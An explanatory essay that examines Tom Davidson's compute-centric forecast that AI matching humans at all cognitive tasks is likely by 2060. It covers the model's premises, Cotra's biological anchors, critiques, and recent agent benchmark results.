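# Could AI perform all human cognitive tasks by around 2060? The forecast and its assumptions

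## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Some forecasters survey researchers, while others build quantitative models. In one influential family of models, forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to produce an AI system as capable as a person, and when anyone could afford that much. The claim that AI able to match people at all mental work will be hard to avoid by 2060 comes from one of these models.

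Tom Davidson presented the Full Takeoff Model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He mainly wanted to estimate the length of takeoff, his term for the period between AI that could do a fifth of human cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Because the model dates the start and end of takeoff, it also forecasts when AI could do all of this work. It extends Bio Anchors, a 2020 framework in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed from comparisons with brains and with evolution. Starting from the same spread of estimates, Davidson got a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors.

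The 2060 claim appears in a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, under the heading "Harder than I thought to avoid AGI by 2060". Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. Davidson uses the term to mean AI, whether one system or many, that could readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. A plainer name for this is full cognitive parity.

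Davidson claims less in the passage than its heading suggests. He writes that after his research, "my probability of AGI by 2060 has risen", but gives no figure there for before or after. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, he said that a world without parity by 2060 had become harder for him to imagine, though "not impossible". The model's median of 2043 implies better-than-even odds by 2060, but only for someone who accepts the model and his inputs.

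The claim was fairly bold in 2023, but many forecasters now consider 2060 late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds even 2043 "on the late side", mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra and Davidson had assumed. The claim is still worth examining, because doing so means asking what would have to be true for progress to be so slow that AI doesn't reach parity by 2060.

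### Which tasks count

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. The second condition makes the definition much broader. In his example of a plumber, the cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan, and even deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the purely physical labour is excluded.

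AI could therefore reach full cognitive parity even if no robot could do a plumber's physical work. Matching lawyers and programmers at desk work would not be enough, though. On a strict reading, AI would also have to make a plumber's moment-to-moment decisions as well as the plumber does, even though most people would count those decisions as manual skill.

"Every" is approximate. Davidson usually writes "~100%", and in the interview he pointed out that parity would technically never arrive if nobody bothered to make AI good at a few obscure tasks. He would rather apply the definition flexibly than let such cases decide whether AI has reached parity.

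To speak of AI that can do some percentage of cognitive tasks, one also needs a way of counting them. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summaries, counts each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

For example, in an economy of two people who each work 40 hours a week, a lawyer might earn $100 an hour and spend half her time drafting contracts, while a clerk earns $20 an hour and only enters data. Together they earn $4,800 a week. Drafting brings in $2,000 of that, so it has a weight of about 42%. Data entry takes twice as many hours but brings in only $800, so it has a weight of about 17%. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, has no weight.

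Fixing the weights at 2020 values keeps the measure constant, since a task's share of income tends to fall once machines take it over. But no economy has a fixed list of tasks, a drawback Davidson concedes, and he expects AI to create new ones.

The weights hardly matter for full parity, which requires AI to perform every task. They matter for partial milestones, above all the 20% threshold, when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020. Davidson estimates that AI at this point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. World output is roughly $100 trillion, about half of it goes to labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A one-off success such as automated driving might reach 5%, while AI that could perform 50% might already be transforming the world. When he wrote, he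 estimated that AI could perform less than 1%.

### What AI could do and what it will be doing

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims only after an insurer spent five years rebuilding its records would fail the second condition. The insurer need not have adopted the system, as long as it could do so profitably within a year.

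AI can *perform* a task once a single copy of it can do the work. In Davidson's usage, it can *automate* the task only when there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the work now. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, automating email requires AI to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. If AI took over email and the office workers turned to programming, replacing all the programmers would then take more copies. Full cognitive parity requires only that AI can perform every cognitive task, so one copy is enough. The 2043 median refers to the stricter milestone, full automation, but in the model the two usually fall within a year of each other.

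AI could reach either milestone before anyone puts it to work. Davidson guessed in the post that AI would take about three years to get from the 20% threshold to being able to do everything, and that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming the AI does what its makers intend. He was not confident in the ten-year estimate. Use would spread more slowly because new technologies typically take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organisations facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. If AI reached parity in 2058, the 2060 claim would be correct even if human accountants still had plenty of work in 2065.

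Parity differs from the target of Bio Anchors, transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People sometimes define this more precisely as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he prefers a definition based on ability, because growth also depends on how people choose to use the technology, and a society might decide to grow slowly. He treats parity as harder to reach than transformative AI and assumes that it takes ten times as much computation.

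Davidson uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. His best guess is that it would follow parity within a year unless humanity chose to go slower. The 2060 claim is only about parity, so one can accept it and reject that guess.

### How to count computation

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training an AI system, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, takes so many operations that people write the totals using powers of ten. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM, which Davidson believed to be the largest training run when he wrote the full report, took about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly ten times as many, or one order of magnitude more.

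Raw FLOP are a poor measure across time, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency of the algorithms × physical computation

He expresses it in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms in 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The physical computation in a training run is the money spent multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The three factors are therefore spending, chips and algorithms. Since they multiply, their growth rates add (if the rates are continuously compounded, as Davidson's are).

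The full report gives an example with round numbers in which spending on the largest training run grows at 30% a year, while FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110%, so it triples every year, since e^1.1 is about 3. Growing by six orders of magnitude takes ln(10⁶) ÷ 1.1 years, or a little under 13. The same calculation gives a date for parity if we also have an estimate of the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that reaches parity. Davidson's median guess for this requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude above PaLM's training compute.

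Training happens once per system, but running the finished system uses computation for as long as it works, so running is naturally measured in FLOP per second. A common median estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. When Davidson wrote, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could be rented for a dollar an hour, so ten of them would have matched the brain estimate for about $10 an hour. This is why he mostly ignores what AI labour would cost. He notes that he could be wrong if heavy demand pushes chip prices back up, or if the first systems able to do a valuable task are very expensive to run.

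Training the system takes far more compute than running it, which also explains why, in the model, enough copies arrive soon after the first. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP spread over a year uses about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished system needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, as Davidson assumes, the same hardware could run about three trillion copies. His own figure, which rests on further assumptions, is about ten trillion. If training required much less compute, the hardware used for it could run fewer copies, and the number of copies could become a constraint.

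### The argument in four premises

Davidson does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it depends on four premises.

1. Some finite amount of effective compute would suffice to train AI that reaches full cognitive parity. In Davidson's version, experts in 2020 could have done it with the ideas of the time, given that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it.
2. As developers approach that amount, AI becomes able to do more and more tasks until it can do every one. Progress does not stall for want of something else, such as training data or a wholly new kind of algorithm.
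3. Spending, chips and algorithms keep improving for long enough to get there.
4. AI that can do only part of the work speeds up the rest, because its profits draw in investment and because it takes over some of the research.

The first two premises overlap, but someone could accept one without the other. They might grant that a computation the size of evolution would produce a mind as able as ours, and still doubt that companies scaling up their present methods will get there task by task. The third premise concerns economics and engineering. Without the fourth, the argument resembles Bio Anchors, which has a median in the 2050s.

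The fourth premise did the most to change Davidson's mind. He used to give more weight to a worry, familiar from growth economics, that if AI can do 90% of tasks, the other 10% will limit its effects. He now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research so much, and attract so much money, that the last 10% would soon be automated too.

He compresses all this into a condition. To avoid parity by 2060, the world must also avoid, before 2040, AI so good that parity follows within a couple of decades through rising investment or AI's own contribution to research. Call that stepping-stone AI. Then

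P(parity by 2060) ≥ P(stepping-stone AI before 2040)

and this much is true by definition. Any disagreement has to be about how high the stepping stone is. In the interview Davidson described it as AI that makes a lot of money and automates a fairly significant fraction of the cognitive work in AI research, and he found it hard to imagine 2040 passing without it. Plenty of people could agree with him there and still doubt that such AI is enough. Does a system that earns well and writes much of the researchers' code really bring everything else within twenty years, the plumber's judgement included? The short form builds a yes into the words "so good that".

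In the long summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson writes that avoiding parity by 2060 probably takes both a large training requirement and a narrow effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio between the training requirement and the effective compute needed for the 20% threshold. For a given training requirement, a narrow gap delays parity because developers must get further with little help from AI, even though parity then comes soon after the threshold. For example, if the training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the threshold at 10³² FLOP and can help its developers through the remaining four. If the gap is one order of magnitude, they have to reach 10³⁵ FLOP with little help from AI.

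A footnote to that sentence calls it "a bit oversimplified" and lists other ways AI could miss the 2060 date. Research on chips and algorithms might yield so little for the money that even the lower thresholds are reached late. Spending on that research cannot take a growing share of the economy forever, and progress will slow once the share levels off. Or AI might have large economic effects but be of little use in AI research, in which case only investment would support the fourth premise.

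## How much computing would be needed to match human cognition

Every date in Davidson's model depends on the training requirement, which nobody can measure because nobody has yet trained AI that reaches parity. To get round this, Cotra started in Bio Anchors from the human brain, the one thing that certainly has general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it.

People can answer that question in very different ways. They might count only what a brain does while its owner grows up, or everything that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra turned the candidate answers into six hypotheses, which she called anchors. For each one she estimated the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and she weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide from a research institute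 that tracks trends in AI, gives these figures:

| Anchor | What Cotra compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on data points of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
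| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

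### Adding up what brains have done

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Google used more than twice that to train PaLM in 2022, and PaLM came nowhere near matching human cognition. Cotra had already judged so small a requirement implausible in 2020, because engineers' creations tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also reasoned that if the requirement were that low, AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, would have had a substantial chance of transforming the world. She set the median for the lifetime anchor, her estimate based on the computation a brain performs while growing up, at 10²⁸ FLOP. That is ten thousand times the brain's own total, and she still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

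For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP, spread over most of a billion years (about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds), is about 5,000 FLOP per second for each animal.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this total is not a firm upper limit, even if repeating the whole of evolution would be enough. Cotra's total covers only animals' nervous systems, and anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. She accepts that this would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. However, researchers can design a network deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations, so they may need to repeat very little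 of what evolution did. Both corrections could be large, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Why horizon length matters so much

The neural-network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a network that, when run, uses about as much computation as a brain.

Cotra measures the computation needed to run the network in FLOP per *subjective second*, the time the system takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. She needs this unit because computers can run at different speeds. A model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a brain, but also reads a thousand times as fast, counts as equal to the brain.

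She then estimates the number of parameters, the adjustable internal numbers of the network, from the ratio of parameters to running computation in existing networks. Scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found in how performance improves with size and data, give the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. The last input is the *effective horizon length*: roughly, how much data the system has to process before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The estimate is then a product:

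training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

When a language model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked against the text immediately, so the horizon is about a second. The horizon could be a year or more for a system that manages building projects, if the only useful feedback is whether the building opens on time.

In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reduced this to a rule of thumb that training requires about 10³⁰ FLOP times the horizon length in seconds. For a system that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the rule implies 10¹⁴ data points. Even if each lasts only one second, that is about three million years of experience.

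The medium-horizon anchor uses horizons from a thousand to a million seconds, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying by 10³⁰ gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which matches the median in the table. With the same network and number of data points, a ten-second horizon gives 10³¹ FLOP and a one-month horizon gives nearly 3 × 10³⁶, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude. The three neural-network anchors together cover horizons from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra called the choice of horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

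People can break most big jobs into small ones, but Cotra explained in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that long horizons might still be necessary, mainly because of learning. She thought a transformative system might have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, such as a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics. To train that ability directly, developers would have the system learn many such skills from scratch, and each attempt would be a single data point that lasted as long as a person takes to learn the skill. This seems to matter more for parity than for transformative AI, because professionals are always learning on the job, and AI that couldn't do so would probably fall short of them at some cognitive tasks.

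The genome anchor assumes a system that runs on as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. It therefore needs far fewer data points, but each has a horizon of years because evolution selects genomes by how whole lives turn out. Cotra raised this anchor's estimate because existing networks don't resemble genomes.

Because Cotra fixes the size of the network in advance, the discovery of a more efficient way to train models can push her forecast later, as became clear in 2022. She had estimated that data needs grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A new result from DeepMind, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, implied that developers who want the most from their computation should increase data in direct proportion to parameters. For a network of fixed, brain-like size, this means more data and a later date. Commenters on the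 *Two-year update* objected that the forecast should not move later when researchers had found a way to train good models with less computation and the old way still worked. They were right that it should move earlier if the level of performance is fixed and the size can vary. Cotra's forecast moves later only because she assumes that AI has to be about as big as a brain.

### The distribution Davidson used

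The three of Cotra's anchors that require the least compute (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 30%, and the next, medium-horizon, brings the total to 60%. Her median for transformative AI therefore falls somewhere around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson's tenfold increase for parity brings that median near his 10³⁶ FLOP.

His other change affects the 2060 claim more directly. In a footnote to the long summary that Open Philanthropy published, he cuts the probability that AI needs more computation than evolution from 10% to 4%. In these cases, parity is most likely to come after 2060 or never. If all of them miss the date, the cut alone adds at most six percentage points to the model's odds of parity by 2060. Someone who thinks Cotra's 10% was already too low, perhaps because of the missing environments, would undo the cut and raise the probability above 10%.

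Davidson also acknowledged that some people consider his median high, and he reran the model with a distribution centred near 10³¹ FLOP, which corresponds to a horizon of about ten seconds under Alexander's rule. This moved the model's median date for full automation from 2043 to about 2034.

Horizon length also affects his estimate of the gap between the early and late milestones. If training with ten-second horizons is enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, but the rest require month-long horizons, the effective FLOP gap is more than five orders of magnitude. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, partly because human intelligence seems to vary a good deal with fairly small differences in brain size.

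### Estimating the requirement from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI proposed estimating the requirement without considering how big a brain is or how long evolution took. He called this method the Direct Approach and summarised it in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). It rests on the idea that indistinguishability implies competence. If nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the AI must be at least as competent as the mathematicians, since otherwise readers could identify its papers by their mistakes.

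Scaling laws make it possible to put numbers on this. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of its prediction error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model couldn't always guess what a person will write next. The avoidable part shrinks predictably as developers add computation. It also equals the evidence that an ideal judge gets from each token of human text, on average, that the model did not write it. So

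tokens needed to tell them apart ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) ÷ avoidable error per token

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the avoidable error is 0.001 per token, measured in natural logarithms, and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens, roughly the length of a short paper. If more training cuts the error to a tenth, the judge needs 46,000. People are worse than ideal judges, so Barnett includes a "slowdown" factor that increases these lengths. A forecaster then has to decide how long a stretch of reliable reasoning AI needs to replace intellectual workers, and can calculate the training computation required to reach it.

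Barnett concluded that, with 2022 algorithms, it would probably take fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP to train a model whose output people could hardly tell from human work, even at lengths greater than an average scientific manuscript. He calls this a soft upper bound because developers may find methods that need less computing than imitating people. The bound is a million times lower than the evolution anchor.

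The weak point of Barnett's estimate is that its scaling laws come from models trained on general internet text. He suggests adding, for example, two orders of magnitude because professional work is harder to imitate, but that may not fix the problem. A scientific paper leaves out most of the dead ends and laboratory work behind it, so AI could learn to write convincing papers without learning to do the research. Cotra makes a similar point in a footnote to her 2022 update, where she says that code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper doesn't contain all the thinking and experimentation behind the experiment. Imitating manuscripts, however many, also wouldn't test the visual judgement of Davidson's plumber. Barnett put his dates somewhat later because general-purpose robots had made little impressive progress.

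Barnett's own estimate for transformative AI was about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ assumes 2020 algorithms, so comparing the two means multiplying Barnett's by the efficiency gained between 2020 and 2023. That gain was about twofold if efficiency doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, or 27-fold if it tripled every year. Barnett's central estimate is then between 2 × 10³² and 3 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, at least several hundred times lower than Davidson's. Davidson's tenfold allowance for parity accounts for part of the difference.

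Despite this low requirement, Barnett put the probability of transformative AI at only 47% before 2043 and 61% before 2060. He thought it would probably arrive within 15 years, or by about 2038, if nothing got in the way, but he also allowed for regulation, wars and the chance that his whole framework was wrong. His main test for transformative AI is that world output grows by more than 30% in a year. Rules that kept capable AI out of hospitals and law firms would delay that growth without delaying parity, so 61% may be too low as an estimate for parity by 2060. It could also be too high, because AI might transform the economy before it could do every cognitive task.

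### Whether brains say anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the Bio Anchors method. He argued that the amount of computation brains or evolution used doesn't tell us how much AI will need, because researchers will build AI in a different way. He also expected new ideas whose effect can't sensibly be measured as a percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander illustrates this in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* with the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920.

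*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to Alexander's retrospective, argues that rough estimation often works surprisingly well, but only when each guess is roughly right. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But an anchor that has nothing to do with how AI develops can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other anchors of the same kind doesn't help. The post's main example is nematodes, worms that account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor even though their nervous systems had no bearing on how humans became intelligent. Cotra kept the figure anyway, which the post takes as a sign that the rest of her reasoning was also detached from reality.

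Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because they roughly cancel out and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This is a good answer to the complaint about worms, but it doesn't address the deeper complaint, since the remaining anchor is also based on the assumption that AI needs about as much computation as a brain.

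His other reply is that the paradigm shift never came. By early 2026, AI was still improving mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander* disputes this and points to test-time compute, which means letting a model work for longer on each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, so other sources must account for much of the improvement. A commenter on the post answered that this source of progress is limited, because letting a model think for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person. Test-time compute is still computation, so it is not a clear example of the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It does count against Bio Anchors in a narrower way, because Cotra's forecast tracks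 only training computation.

Yudkowsky argued that Bio Anchors gave dates that were too late. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. According to a summary on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, he reluctantly placed the right comparison for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, and expected new ideas to move AI towards the childhood end, which needs less computation. On Cotra's figures that range covers thirteen orders of magnitude, so it hardly narrows the estimate. A sceptic about 2060 can agree with him that brains are a poor guide to the computation required, but needs another reason to think that the true requirement is higher than Cotra's estimates, or that existing methods won't match human cognition however much computation they use.

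### How the estimates have aged

Bio Anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Her forecast reached 60% at about 2064, so her original odds for 2060 were a little under 60%.

Two years later Cotra had moved to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, mainly because she now required less of the AI. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon automate everything else. She also came to think that AI research might need only short horizons, because it offers so much code to learn from, and that AI able to do it might not have to learn new skills efficiently. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought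 in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

Much of this revision doesn't carry over to parity, unless AI that automates AI research really does bring the rapid progress she expected.

Her revised forecast also has a long tail. Readers pointed out that she gave only a 20% chance of transformative AI in the 2040s if it hadn't arrived by 2040. She defended the general shape by arguing that spending can rise quickly while it is low, but that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing it at that pace. This limit on spending growth is a more useful argument for thinking AI won't match human cognition by 2060 than any argument about brains.

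As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later observed, none of the changes in the 2022 update was simply to assume faster algorithmic progress. Underestimating that progress turned out to be the biggest mistake. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, though they had left out the trend towards longer training runs. They had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

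Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because the study's task was narrow and easy to optimise for. Even without that adjustment, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been only about 70% a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised her for using single values for inputs like this one, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that such an elaborate model depended on just one or two numbers. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the historical trend towards cheaper computation, and mentioned algorithms only briefly.

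A rough calculation shows that errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the training requirement. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Davidson's 10³⁶ is about 12.5 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes 22 or 23 years, close to his date of 2043. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 12, close to the 2030 that Crox got by putting the measured rates into Davidson's model. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds just under two years at the slower rate and about one at the faster. Multiplying Davidson's median requirement by a million would delay parity by 11 years at the slower rate, to about 2054. Pushing the date past 2060 would take an enormous requirement or, more plausibly, much slower growth.

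The same calculation partly tests the anchors. At the measured rate, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ effective FLOP around 2024. About a year later they passed ten times that amount, which is Davidson's allowance for parity. AI didn't reach parity, so the lifetime anchor, the smallest of them, now looks too low. If growth continues, the largest runs will reach the short-horizon anchor's 10³² effective FLOP around 2028.

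Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed. He cites METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. By early 2026 these systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and they still hadn't reached parity with humans. But METR measures how long a task AI can finish, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system must work during training before it gets useful feedback. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next token, with a horizon of about a second. If systems trained largely this way can now do hours of work, that is some evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra first expected, and that the computing requirement is towards the lower end of her range.

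## Whether more computing would reach every cognitive task

Davidson's model can produce a date only if the training requirement is finite. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he assumes that improving and scaling up existing machine-learning methods would be enough to reach parity. Even an idea that let AI learn a repair from a single demonstration would enter the model only as a large reduction in the training requirement.

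Each cognitive task then has a threshold:

AI can perform task i once E ≥ Eᵢ

Here E is the effective compute in the largest training run, Eᵢ is the amount task i needs, and the training requirement is the highest of these thresholds. If any task has no finite threshold, AI never reaches parity. Davidson's "every" allows exceptions for a few obscure tasks, but not for an ability such as learning on the job, which thousands of occupations depend on.

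Among the model's limitations, Davidson lists its silence about data and about training environments, the real or simulated settings in which a system practises. Suppose a task needs enough data as well as enough computation:

AI can perform task i once E ≥ Eᵢ and D ≥ Dᵢ

Extra computation achieves nothing when data runs short, though Davidson suggests that a fuller framework might let developers make up for missing data with more computation. A shortage would then raise the training requirement by a finite amount, and each extra order of magnitude would delay parity by a year or two. If computation cannot replace the data, parity has to wait until the data is available, and the model does not predict when that will be. If parity requires a new idea, its date depends on when somebody has that idea.

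The assumption covers anything that Davidson's imagined experts of 2020 would discover in their years of experimenting. To reject it, a sceptic has to think that researchers with vastly more computation still wouldn't find what is missing, not just that today's methods fall short.

### What AI agents finish and what they leave undone

The best evidence comes from agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own using ordinary software. By mid-2026 they had almost solved OSWorld, a test of computer use in which the typical task takes a person about two minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 harder tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank charges, and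 finding the employee's details in an old report, and it must change its plan when a new email arrives halfway through.

The benchmark has two scores. If s is the share of credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then, as *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out,

partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) ÷ N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

An agent that completed 90% of every task would have a partial score of 90 and a binary score of zero. Opus 4.8, the best of the seven models in the original comparison, had a partial score of 54.8 and a binary score of 20.6. The tasks it finished contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so it earned about 43% of the credit on the others on average and was usually far from finishing them. No model in the researchers' plot of results by task length had finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

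The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. They rarely failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on fixing mistakes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar split in much longer work. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how far people can control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

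They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When automated reviews criticised the research design, they added caveats instead of changing it, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the unspent budget shows that a shortage of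 computation while they worked wasn't what stopped these agents. More computation in *training* might still have given them better judgement, and that is what Davidson's premise is about.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long professional tasks in eleven fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters probably lowered some results in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but SemiAnalysis doesn't attribute the zeros in law to them.

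AI agents also often fail at personal chores. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which tests them on tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. On one task, the agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases.

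Some results point the other way. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as modelling and animating a pair of earbuds, at least as well as the professional who did the job. The projects take people 29 hours on average. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. In chip design, OpenAI claimed in November that its model had improved circuits in AMD's main graphics processor by up to 14% over heavily optimised versions, making about a year's normal progress in less than five months. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and software can check that a redesigned circuit still behaves correctly and measure its speed, size and power use, so good answers are much easier to tell from bad ones than in either of the research projects.

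### Too little data about long or tacit work

Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no similar supply of records of people completing work tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes how hard it was to find realistic tasks for a benchmark. Companies seldom publish complete workflows, which contain sensitive data and depend on private tools, so public material consists mostly of introductory tutorials and fixes for isolated problems. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, and interviews worked well but were expensive. A language model asked to invent tasks proposed unrealistic files and strings of unrelated steps. A small group of trained annotators ended up writing about 90% of the benchmark by hand. A developer who wants millions of such tasks for training faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

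Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words, is even scarcer. A senior lawyer may know that a clause will annoy the other side but never have written down why.

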